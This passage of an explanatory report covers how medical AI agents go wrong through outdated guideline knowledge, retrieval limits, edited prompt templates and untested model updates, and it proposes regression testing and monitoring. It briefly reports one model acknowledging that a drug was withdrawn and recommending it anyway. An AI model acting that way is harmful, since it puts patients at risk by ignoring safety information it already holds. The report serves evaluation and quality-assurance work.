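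The change was also less sudden than the publication date makes it look. The American Heart Association had already issued a statement about these patients, *Management of Stage 1 Hypertension in Adults With a Low 10-Year Risk*, and said in a news release that medication can help if lifestyle change does not. Some doctors may therefore have already disagreed with the agent's reply in July.

The vendor's test is now outdated, like the library, because its agreed answer for this woman is also wrong. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) report in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* that only 43.8% of the lung-cancer questions in an older test still matched current guidance.

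### Reviews that changed their conclusions

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, looked for outdated knowledge in models using systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. They collected the abstracts of reviews from 2000 to January 2024 by Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in such work. They then used GPT-4o mini to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information, which produced 16,501 question-verdict pairs. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked 100 pairs and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

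Cochrane updates some reviews as new studies appear. The researchers found 1,535 questions with more than one version of the review, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. Annotators checked all 512 by hand. For example, a 2014 review supported giving probiotics to very premature babies to prevent a dangerous bowel disease, but the 2023 version called for more large trials. Most often, though, the verdict changed from too little evidence to a firm conclusion.

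Eight models answered the questions without access to any documents. The paper reports F1 scores instead of accuracy. For each verdict, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is how often the model is right when it gives that verdict, and recall R is how often the model gives that verdict when it is the correct one. The table gives the average over the three verdicts, on a scale where a perfect score is 100 and random guessing would score about 33.

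| Model | All questions | Changed questions, old verdict as the answer | Changed questions, new verdict as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 45.7 | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3 | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.7 | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 37.9 | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B (medical) | 36.5 | 35.9 | 33.1 |
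| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 40.9 | 36.3 | 35.3 |

All eight models did worse on the changed questions than on the full set, with average scores of 32.3 and 40.7. The table gives only weak support for the paper's conclusion that every model relies on outdated knowledge. Six models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, but Llama and OLMo did the reverse. The average scores against the old and new verdicts are almost equal (32.6 and 32.3), and both are close to what guessing would score. The models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the changed questions, and picking one of three verdicts at random would produce it 33% of the time. These questions may be hard because evidence that has shifted once is often finely balanced.

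The results by year are more convincing. The models' average score was lower for every year of questions after 2016 than for any earlier year. Their training data ran into 2023, so the cutoff cannot explain a decline that begins in 2017. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could count how often each review's title appears in it. They found older titles more often. They suggest that a model learns an old finding more firmly because people have had longer to repeat it on websites and in later papers. Mistral, for example, cited the 2014 review to support its answer on probiotics.

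### Questions that offer the superseded answer

A multiple-choice test can separate outdated knowledge from ordinary error by including the old answer as one of several wrong options. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, TempoMed-Bench, built from successive guidelines by the same organisation on the same topic. Language models extracted the differences between versions, checked them and wrote 721 questions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible recommendations that appear in neither version, and "I don't know".

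GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the old one 15.1% and the two invented ones a combined 2.9%. On average, it chose the old answer about ten times as often as each invented one. GPT-4.1's results were similar. Smaller models made more mistakes of both kinds. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, chose the old answer 25.3% of the time and an invented one 14.0%. These results are better evidence of outdated knowledge than the Cochrane results, because random errors would have fallen more often on the two invented answers than on the single old one.

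Accuracy also fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at a model's cutoff. Much like Vladika and colleagues, the researchers attribute this to recent guidance appearing less often in the training text. So a vendor should not assume that a model with a cutoff in January 2026 knows the guidelines of 2025 as well as those of 2015. Newer models may do better than GPT-5, but they also learn from text in which old advice has had more time to accumulate.

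### MedKIT: adding new evidence to a model

A provider, or a vendor that runs its own open-weight model, could try to correct the model directly. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with evidence on cancer treatment. The researchers took 6,196 comparisons of two treatments, dated 1960 to 2026, from HemOnc.org, a curated database of cancer trials. Each comparison records whether one treatment was superior, inferior or no different in a particular situation. For the main experiment, the researchers used the 283 comparisons published since the start of 2025 and added them in 48 weekly batches.

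They tried 12 methods on five models with four or eight billion parameters. The methods fall into three families:

- Knowledge editing changes or overrides what the model does with a particular fact. MEMIT rewrites selected weights, GRACE stores corrections that take effect when a matching question arrives, and MEMOIR keeps new facts in an added memory.
- Continued training teaches the model the new facts through further rounds of training. SEEKR, the best of these methods, also repeats some earlier examples so that the model does not forget them.
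- Retrieval leaves the model alone and adds documents to the prompt. BM25, a standard search method, ranks documents by the words they share with the question.

Suppose a trial found treatment A inferior to treatment B. The researchers asked the model to compare A with B, reworded the question, and then asked it to compare B with A. Next they asked for an open-ended comparison, and then for a treatment recommendation given only the patient's condition and situation. They also asked about unrelated cancer facts to check for damage.

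Before any update, the models answered the original question correctly about 35% of the time, close to chance for three options. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over the five models. The last row gives the results when the prompt included the abstract of the right trial.

| Method | Original question | Reworded | Order reversed | Open comparison | Treatment advice | Unrelated facts |
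|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKR | +64.3 | +50.9 | +27.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −4.2 |
| MEMOIR | +60.1 | +51.2 | +13.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +1.7 |
| GRACE | +46.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| MEMIT | +20.8 | +11.6 | −5.2 | −59.4 | −18.5 | −27.3 |
| BM25 retrieval | +11.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Right abstract supplied | +27.6 | +19.0 | +23.4 | +18.8 | +39.8 | – |

SEEKR almost always produced the right answer to the original question, but its treatment advice did not improve at all. Supplying the right abstract raised scores on the advice task by 40 points, which shows that the task was achievable. A model updated in this way might state the 2025 blood-pressure rule when asked and still tell the woman with 134/84 to carry on without tablets. A vendor that tested the update only by asking for the rule would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

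MEMIT did the most damage of the methods in the table. It made the models' answers about unrelated cancer facts much worse and cut their performance on general tests of knowledge and reasoning by about 36%. AlphaEdit, a related method, cut it by 79%. The average for SEEKR does not show how much the models differed. Four of the five kept their unrelated knowledge almost intact, but Bio-Medical-Llama-3 lost 21 points on it, and 30 or more with the two other continued-training methods.

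Models also lost some of what they had gained from earlier updates as they learned new ones. SEEKR's gain was about 51 points on the batch it had just learned but only 30 on earlier batches. MEMOIR's gain fell from 47 points to 17. Anyone who updates a model weekly therefore has to retest older facts along with the new ones.

GPT-4o scored the open-ended answers. Its scores agreed well with two clinicians' scores on the comparisons (correlation 0.83) and less well on the treatment advice (0.64). The tested models were small, and larger ones may apply new facts more easily. The gap between recalling a fact and using it isn't confined to cancer trials, since Thede and colleagues also found it in a smaller experiment with general knowledge from Wikidata.

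### Withdrawn and banned drugs

Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, was withdrawn worldwide in 2004 because of its risks to the heart. In *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models still recommend such drugs. They wrote 103 multiple-choice questions covering 97 drugs, based on the drug database DrugBank. The intended answer to each question is a drug that a regulator has since withdrawn, banned or given a black box warning, the strongest warning the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts on a label.

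| Model | Chose the intended drug | Recommended any option | Recommended any option, with safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.2% | 98.1% | 38.8% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.5% | 99.0% | 35.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.6% | 90.3% | 35.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.7% | 94.2% | 40.8% |

The paper calls the first column accuracy, although a high score here is bad. It calls the other two the "hallucination error rate", which it describes as the rate of recommending withdrawn drugs. But this rate is higher than the share of answers that named the intended drug, and its relation to the paper's penalty score suggests that it counts every answer that was not a refusal. The first column is therefore the better measure of how often a model chose the intended drug.

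Even those figures are weak evidence of how often patients would get such advice. The prompt asked the model to explain why the correct option was correct and to finish by naming its letter, which discouraged it from answering that no option was suitable. The prompt did not ask whether the drugs were still on sale. Drugs with a black box warning remain on the market, and recommending one can be appropriate. With 103 questions, the margin of error for a result of 77% is about eight percentage points either way, but the selection of questions matters far more. The researchers chose every question to trigger the error, so a rate of 77% or 97% applies to this set and not to ordinary prescribing questions.

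The results don't show that the models lacked up-to-date information either. Rofecoxib was withdrawn about two decades before these models were trained, so their training text almost certainly described the withdrawal. More likely, the models treated the task as an exam and picked the drug that best fitted the symptoms. The researchers saw this in a few trials of commercial models with web browsing. In one, GPT-5.3 acknowledged that a drug had been withdrawn and recommended it anyway. They ran too few of these trials to give a failure rate.

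The safety check in the last column uses the same model in three roles: one proposes a drug, another extracts its name, and the third searches the web for bans and withdrawals. If the search finds one, the first role must propose again, up to three times. With the check, the share of questions that got a recommendation fell from an average of 96% to 38%. The check clearly stops some bad recommendations, but the test cannot measure how many good ones it would also stop. A program that refused every question would get a perfect safety score. To measure that, a vendor would need to add questions about drugs still in normal use and let the model answer freely.

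The dataset also treats withdrawal as a yes or no. Regulators no longer allow bromfenac, one of the commercial examples, as an oral painkiller, but doctors still use it as eye drops. An agent that searched only for the drug's name could reject a legitimate prescription or approve a dangerous one.

### Why retrieval helps only in part

Retrieval, the obvious remedy for a vendor that cannot change its base model, usually helped in these studies, but less than one might expect. The tests and measures differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row.

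| Study and model | Documents added | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladika and colleagues, five models | The top PubMed abstract | F1 of 26.0 to 34.1 | F1 of 35.4 to 42.2 |
| Guan, Jin and colleagues, GPT-5 | Results from ToolUniverse, a set of research tools | 79.7% | 85.3% |
| The same, GPT-5 | Results from Biomni, a biomedical agent | 79.7% | 76.6% |
| The same, GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse; Biomni | 78.1% | 76.9%; 79.2% |
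| Thede and colleagues, five small models | Trial abstracts found by BM25 | About 35% | About 46% |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Documents from two retrieval methods | 57.6% | 59.6%; 60.0% |

In Huang and colleagues' study, retrieval slightly improved the small model's answers about cancer staging but lowered its score on a separate test based on real clinicians' conversations, from 0.247 to 0.177 with one method and to 0.195 with the other. Extra documents can evidently distract a small model, so that it answers some questions worse than it would without them.

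One problem is old material left in the index, the collection of documents the program searches. A search program ranks passages by how well they match the question, and a superseded passage usually matches as well as its replacement. Vladika and colleagues took PubMed's first result, whatever its date, and they suggest that future systems also rank evidence by recency and quality. Thede and colleagues compared an index that already held all the pre-2025 evidence with one that started empty and received only the new trials. The search found the right trial much more often in the second index. Most of the older documents described other trials, not superseded versions of the new ones, so this experiment shows that a large archive makes new evidence harder to find even when the archive is accurate.

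The patient's wording makes the search even harder. BM25 placed the right abstract among its top three results 40% of the time when the question named both treatments, but 0% of the time when it asked for a recommendation and gave only the condition and the situation. A search based on meaning reached 3% on this second kind of question. Patients often ask questions of this kind. The woman who asks whether she needs tablets will not mention stage 1 hypertension or the PREVENT equations, but the passage she needs may contain both.

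A vendor may add the 2025 guideline and forget to remove the old one. The search program could then return both, and the template's instruction to rely on the supplied passages would not settle which one the model should follow. Guan, Jin and colleagues present as representative a case in which the agent found the correct guideline, but a web search added other documents and the model gave the wrong answer. They blame the failure mainly on conflicts between the retrieved sources.

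A model may also rely on what it learned in training over newer information in its prompt. GPT-5.3 seems to have done this when it recommended a drug it had just described as withdrawn. But results from Thede and colleagues suggest that the bigger problem, at least in small models, is working out a trial's conclusion from its abstract. The models answered the original question correctly about 63% of the time when the prompt included the right abstract, and about 95% of the time when it stated the conclusion outright.

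This suggests giving the blood-pressure agent a short, dated statement of each current rule rather than a long guideline document. For example, a passage could state that the guideline of August 14, 2025 recommends starting medicine for low-risk adults whose blood pressure is still at or above 130/80 after three to six months of lifestyle changes. The vendor would also have to remove the 2017 version and replace the risk calculator. It should then test the agent with the woman's own question, because a question that quotes the guideline would make the search much easier.

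### Which authority, and on what date

Sometimes two conflicting official recommendations are both current. *Adherence of Free-Tier Large Language Models* notes that the European Society of Cardiology revised its blood-pressure categories and treatment targets in 2024. Under that guideline, a low-risk adult at 134/84 should continue lifestyle measures and does not need medicine. The agent's reply to the woman is therefore out of date at a clinic in Boston but correct at one that follows the European guideline. A search program that always selected the newest document would give the European clinic the American rule.

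Official bodies in the same country can disagree too. In May 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccination for all healthy children and left the decision to parents and their doctors. In August the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended the vaccine for every child aged 6 to 23 months. An agent that followed one body would have contradicted the other, and updating its library more often would not have resolved the conflict.

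The right answer depends on the authority a that the clinic has chosen to follow and on the date t, so the formula for expected error can write it as y_a,t(x). An error rate means little without specifying both. If two reviewers grade the same vaccine replies, one by the CDC's advice and the other by the Academy's, they may report different error rates for an agent that has not changed.

Stating the authority and date in the prompt is not enough, because models are poor at recalling what a particular guideline said. When Guan, Jin and colleagues asked GPT-5 about superseded guidelines by year, it answered 37.7% of the questions correctly, or 51.9% with ToolUniverse. They also asked models whether they agreed with an old and a new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Correct answers would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5's answers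 did so in 3.6% of cases, and in 78.2% they followed no consistent pattern from year to year.

The clinic therefore has to choose the authority itself and make sure the agent has that authority's current text. If the clinic switches authorities, some of the agent's old answers become wrong that day, even though no guideline has changed.

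## Prompt templates that stop working: edits, new models and untested wording

An agent with up-to-date guidelines can still give worse answers than it did last month if its prompt template no longer works as intended. Prompt template degradation happens either because someone edited the template or because something it depends on changed, such as the base model, the patient data or the tools.

### Three changes to one template

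Here is a short invented template for the blood-pressure agent, with its slots in braces.

> 1. Answer in plain words and rely on the guideline passages below.
> 2. Never change a dose.
> 3. If the patient mentions fainting, chest pain or a fall, alert a nurse before you reply.
> 4. Check your answer against the patient's medicines: {medicines}
> 5. Guideline passages: {passages}
> 6. Patient's message: {message}

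**An added instruction.** Nurses complain that the agent alerts them about falls that happened years ago, so the vendor adds a line to the template: "Do not alert a nurse about symptoms that have passed." A patient then writes that she fainted this morning, feels fine now and wants to know about tonight's tablet. With the old template, the agent alerts a nurse and replies, "Fainting needs a call today. A nurse will phone you before your tablet is due." With the new line, it alerts nobody and replies, "I'm glad you feel better. Stand up slowly and take your tablet as usual." The new line conflicts with line 3, and the model follows the new one.

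**A renamed field.** The record system's supplier renames the field "medicines" to "active_medicines". The vendor's software finds nothing under the old name, so line 4 now ends at the colon, with no medicines listed. A patient who takes spironolactone asks whether a salt substitute would help. Many substitutes contain potassium, which spironolactone makes the body retain, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. The agent used to reply, "Please avoid salt substitutes that contain potassium, because you take spironolactone." Now it replies, "Yes, a salt substitute is a good way to cut down on sodium," which is reasonable advice for many patients but dangerous for her.

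**A new base model.** The provider retires the old model and the vendor moves to its successor. A patient writes that everything went black for a second on the stairs and she had to grab the rail. The old model would have treated this as a mention of fainting, alerted a nurse and replied, "That sounds like a near-faint. A nurse will phone you this afternoon." The new model applies line 3 literally. Because she did not say that she fainted or fell, it doesn't alert a nurse and replies, "This can happen when you climb quickly. Hold the rail and pause between steps."

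The template's edit history would show only the added instruction, because renaming the field or replacing the model didn't change the file the vendor had tested. A simple software check can block a prompt with an empty medicine slot, but the vendor has to run patients' messages through a new model to find out how it responds to line 3.

Conflicts also become harder to spot as a template grows. A template with n instructions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, or 45 pairs for 10 instructions and 780 for 40.

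### How much wording and format matter

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much a template's layout alone can affect accuracy. They kept the wording and changed only details such as capital letters, separators, spacing and the numbering of answer options. For each task, they calculated the spread between the best and worst formats:

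spread = max_i m(p_i, D) − min_i m(p_i, D)

Here p_i is one format, D is the set of test questions and m is the model's accuracy. On 53 tasks with ten random formats each, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread was 76 points, with the open-weight model LLaMA-2-13B. In a wider search of 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

A prompt format that suited one model did not necessarily suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, the losing model won by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time. A vendor that tunes its template on one model may therefore lose some of the benefit when it moves to the next, though all of these models are now obsolete.

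Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 templates each and compared rigid scoring with an LLM judge that accepted any answer with the right meaning. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with rigid scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. People also graded a sample of the answers. For 73% of the questions, the 12 templates produced answers that were all right or all wrong. The figure was only 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, so changing the template could still change individual answers even when average accuracy was stable.

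Deployed agents often include software that accepts answers only in an exact format, such as the nurse-alert software that would have missed GPT-4's capitalised "Yes". A vendor that tests its template with a lenient LLM judge also needs to test whether the software can read the answers.

### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Larger and newer models seem steadier when a prompt's wording changes but it still asks for the same thing. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open-weight models and found less sensitivity in larger models and in those fine-tuned on example tasks. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Sclar and colleagues that neither size nor such training removed the problem.

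Studies of medical images also show a gap between strong and weak models. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), strong models mostly gave the same answers when the prompt was reworded. Two weaker models scored 0.391 and 0.046 for agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Gemma refused to answer 1% of the time with one wording of a question about pneumonia, but 45% and 84% with two others.

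The best evidence on the newest models concerns patients' wording, not templates. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, rewrote 400 real hospital cases in six styles, including anxious, very polite and dialect versions, while keeping the medical facts the same. For each of five leading models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, diagnostic accuracy varied by less than three points across the styles. The non-standard styles appeared to lose 6.85 points of information under keyword scoring only because the models repeated the patients' words instead of using standard medical terms. The older models in Gourabathina and colleagues' study changed their advice when the tone changed, but that study tested advice on where to seek care, while Xia gave the models a complete record and asked for a diagnosis. Xia also used the same system prompt throughout,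 so the results do not show how these models would respond to an edited template.

Changing what the template asks for can still have a large effect. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models tasks based on the records of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat. They worded each task as a focused question, a broad request and a detailed checklist, and kept the records and grading criteria the same. The broad wording lowered the quality of decisions in all 30 models. The checklist raised it, but the answers then contained more claims that the record did not support and broke more safety rules. A vendor whose agent keeps leaving out follow-up appointments might add a checklist and see better decisions in its test, but could miss the new errors unless it scores them separately.

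The required answer format can also change a model's accuracy. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one asthma case, GPT-5.2 advised emergency care in all 25 free-text replies but in only 4 of 25 when it had to pick a letter. Two Claude models got every reply right in both formats. More capable models are not always steadier. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini lost accuracy when medical questions came without answer options, while several smaller open-weight models did better without them.

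Editing a prompt can improve results on one task and worsen them on another. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* tested GPT-4o on detecting medical devices in chest X-rays. The model found 80% of breathing tubes when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but 32% with a minimal prompt. The minimal prompt raised its detection of a type of heart catheter from 40% to 60%.

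Sensitivity to prompts also varies between steps of the same system. *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* describes a system that first extracts evidence from each clinical note and then reasons over all of it. Different prompts changed the extraction scores by up to 13%, and replacing several yes-or-no output fields with a single category consistently made extraction worse. Changing the reasoning prompt made no significant difference. A vendor with limited time should probably put more of its testing into the extraction prompts.

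General advice on writing prompts may fail on a specialised model. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical model. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy by 5.7%, and adding worked examples lowered it by 11.9%. Both techniques often help general-purpose models, so a template that uses them could reduce accuracy if the vendor switched from a general-purpose model to a medical one.

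*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) comes close to showing what happens when a vendor keeps its template and replaces the model. The study tested 15 chatbots with the same system prompt on 112 invented psychiatric cases, each at one of four levels of urgency. The table compares the newer model with the older one in each of four families, in percentage points.

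| Older and newer model | Overall accuracy | Emergencies recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6 | −5.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | +25.0 | −3.6 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| Grok-3 and Grok-4 | +6.8 | +4.2 |

Only 28 of the cases were emergencies, so a difference of 3.6 points is a single case and could easily be chance. Gemini's gain of 25 points is much harder to attribute to chance. Part of every difference may come from the patients' messages, because a language model wrote new ones for each chatbot. Still, newer models were not reliably better with the same instructions, and a model's overall accuracy did not predict how well it recognised emergencies.

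None of these studies tested many equivalent templates on one of the newest models working as a medical agent with tools. The drop in sensitivity to wording is well supported for questions with a single answer, but mostly untested for the long templates that vendors use.

### A one-line edit to Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, provides a measured example of an edited prompt making a deployed agent worse, although its problems do not measure any risk to patients. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product; the models behind it had not changed.

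| Change | In effect in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Faster answers that seemed less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Lower coding quality |

Only the length limits were an edit to the prompt. Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length. Before releasing it, Anthropic added a line that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the line with the model.

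While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt to measure what each one did, a method called ablation. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the length limits in its April 20 release, four days after adding them. It reversed the change this quickly partly by luck, because it was already investigating the two earlier faults.

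The original tests missed the drop because they covered too little. Anthropic also says that too few of its staff were using the public version of Claude Code. At first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, partly because each of the three changes affected different users at different times. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), one user, Stella Laurenzo, examined 6,852 session files and found that Claude Code had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. The cut in reasoning effort would explain her results at least as well as the length limits would.

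Anthropic wrote the length limits to suit Opus 4.7, but they also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The company now restricts model-specific instructions to the model they target. It also runs a broad set of tests on every model for each change to the system prompt, and releases riskier changes gradually.

A medical vendor could easily make a similar edit. For example, if patients complain that replies are too long, the vendor might limit them to 60 words, and the model might then drop the sentence about when to call an ambulance. These replies would still pass a test that checks only whether the advice is correct. Anthropic also had many users who could report problems through a feedback command in the product, but a patient who gets a shorter reply doesn't know what is missing and so can't report it.

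### Prompt revisions in hospitals

The hospital evidence comes mainly from systems that draft replies to patients' messages for a clinician to edit and send. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes such a system at a large Dutch hospital, built into Epic's record software. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted messages as general questions, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own template. The software filled in details such as the patient's age, allergies and medicines, and GPT-4 then wrote the draft. An update to the sorting model could therefore match a message with the wrong template, even if all four templates still worked.

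*Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of revising prompts at UW Health in Wisconsin. From April to August 2023, 27 physicians received drafts that GPT-4 generated from the hospital's original prompts. The hospital then used a re-engineered prompt until December. To create it, the team had ChatGPT paraphrase a starting prompt 20 times and kept the five versions that were most predictable to a language model. They added example replies, generated 25 outputs and chose the prompt whose outputs came closest to reference answers written by experts.

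| | Original prompts | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 3,882 | 3,723 |
| Rated "thumbs down" | 12.0% | 8.2% |
| Used in a reply | 778 (20.0%) | 549 (14.7%) |

Physicians disliked fewer of the new drafts but did not use more of them. Afshar and colleagues found that use fell significantly after adjusting for differences between physicians. They suggest that the physicians had already formed an opinion of the drafts and no longer changed their habits when quality improved. When the hospital later added 17 nurses and more training, use rose to 35.8% with the same prompt. A clinic that judged quality by usage would have wrongly concluded that the drafts first got worse and then got better.

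The study had no comparison group that kept the original prompts, so other changes during 2023, including any update to GPT-4, may have affected the ratings. It also did not measure whether patients were better off.

Paraphrasing a prompt can also change its instructions. The paraphrases were supposed to keep the meaning of the original, but one of the five finalists tells the model to avoid mentioning other physicians, while another tells it not to make referrals to them. A model could follow the first instruction and still suggest seeing a specialist, but the second rules that out. When someone uses a chatbot to tidy up a template, comparing the two versions instruction by instruction can reveal such changes.

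*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Several studies stressed the need to keep revising the prompts. The UW Health study compared two prompts, and the Dutch study lasted only 16 weeks. Neither followed an unchanged template for many months while the model and records changed, so nobody knows how quickly medical templates degrade in practice.

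### Regression testing for prompts

Software developers rerun a fixed set of regression tests after each change to check that they haven't broken anything that used to work. A single failure usually means there is a bug. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) explain why this approach needs adapting for language models. They had five versions of GPT-3.5 classify online comments as toxic or harmless, using four prompts, and treated each move from an older version to a newer one as an update. The models are obsolete and the task is not medical, but the difficulties the researchers found also apply to medical agents.

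Across the updates, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. Of the updates that improved overall accuracy, 87.9% still made at least one correct answer wrong. If every newly wrong answer blocked a release, the vendor could almost never update anything. But overall accuracy can hide serious harm. In one of the two datasets, 90% of the newly wrong answers were about toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the data. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend grouping cases by type and failing the test when any group's score drops by more than a set amount.

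The effect of a model update also depends on the prompt. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, accuracy on one dataset fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two examples. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of prompt and model, and a vendor needs to record the two together.

Random variation between runs can also make a test fail. Running each case several times shows how often this happens, but not which cases the next update will break. In 63.8% of the cases that went from right to wrong, the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeat runs.

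For the blood-pressure agent, the vendor would save the template, the base model's dated version, the retrieval settings and the guideline library under one version number. It would then run a reference set through the old and new versions. In this invented example, the set has 300 cases, the vendor runs each one five times, and the new version differs only in the instruction not to alert a nurse about symptoms that have passed.

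| Type of case | Runs per version | Failures, old version | Failures, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions (200 cases) | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) | 22 (2.2%) |
| Medicine combinations (60 cases) | 300 | 24 (8.0%) | 24 (8.0%) |
| Urgent symptoms (40 cases) | 200 | 4 (2.0%) | 20 (10.0%) |
| All | 1,500 | 68 (4.5%) | 66 (4.4%) |

The overall failure rate has fallen slightly because the agent no longer alerts nurses about old falls, but failures on urgent cases have risen fivefold. The repeated runs help explain why. Suppose the 4 failures with the old version came from four different cases, each of which failed once in five runs. The 20 failures with the new version come from four cases that failed every time, and in all four the patient says she feels better now. A fault in the instructions causes these failures, so they will recur if the vendor repeats the test. The vendor has also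 tested only 40 urgent cases, not 200, because five runs of one message don't show how the agent handles other messages.

Detecting small changes requires many more cases. A vendor would need about 2,900 separate cases for each version to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%, with the usual 80% chance of detection and 5% chance of a false alarm. Running the same cases through both versions greatly reduces the number needed. If 5% of cases went from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 600 cases would be enough to detect the same fall.

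*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) turns this approach into a procedure for products such as clinical research software. It lists instability under change as one of six risks. To control this risk, the developer keeps a frozen set of important cases and past failures, and reruns it whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval method or a large part of the document library changes. The new answers may be worded differently from the old ones, but they must not contain new factual errors or weaker refusals. The framework sets no thresholds for these comparisons, and Zhou acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it across several organisations.

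Zhou also suggests matching the amount of testing to the size of the change. A new model provider might require the full set of tests and simulated attacks, while a minor edit to the prompt might need only part of the set. In the Claude Code case, however, the length limits were a single line of text, and only a broader set of tests revealed the damage. A safer rule for a medical agent would be to run every urgent case after any edit, however small.

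Zhou's list of triggers would also miss model updates that a provider makes without notice, so the vendor needs to run the tests on a schedule as well as after its own changes. The list leaves out changes to the record system too, such as the renamed field that caused the dangerous advice about salt substitutes. Even a scheduled test would miss that fault if the vendor stored its test prompts with the medicines already filled in. To catch it, the vendor needs to put an invented patient in the clinic's record system, with spironolactone on her medicine list, and have each test fetch that list the way the agent does.

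## Monitoring a language model in a hospital: what to measure and how soon a change shows

Regression tests cover one agent at a time, but a hospital may run dozens of tools on the same base model. The hospital has to decide what to measure in each tool and how many outputs clinicians have time to read.

### Why language models need not get worse with age

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes capability-based monitoring, in which hospitals monitor language models by ability, such as summarising, rather than tool by tool.

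Kellogg and colleagues contrast LLMs with older prediction models. A sepsis model, for example, learns one task from one set of past patients and always fits those patients best. Its performance falls as the patients change, so hospitals sensibly monitor it for that decline. An LLM did not learn its hospital tasks from any particular group of patients. Most clinical work is probably already outside its training data, yet it can still summarise a visit or answer a question. Kellogg and colleagues conclude that a change in patients is not enough reason to assume an LLM will degrade. They do expect its behaviour to vary with the prompt, the setting and the state of medical knowledge, and to differ between groups of patients in ways that are hard to predict.

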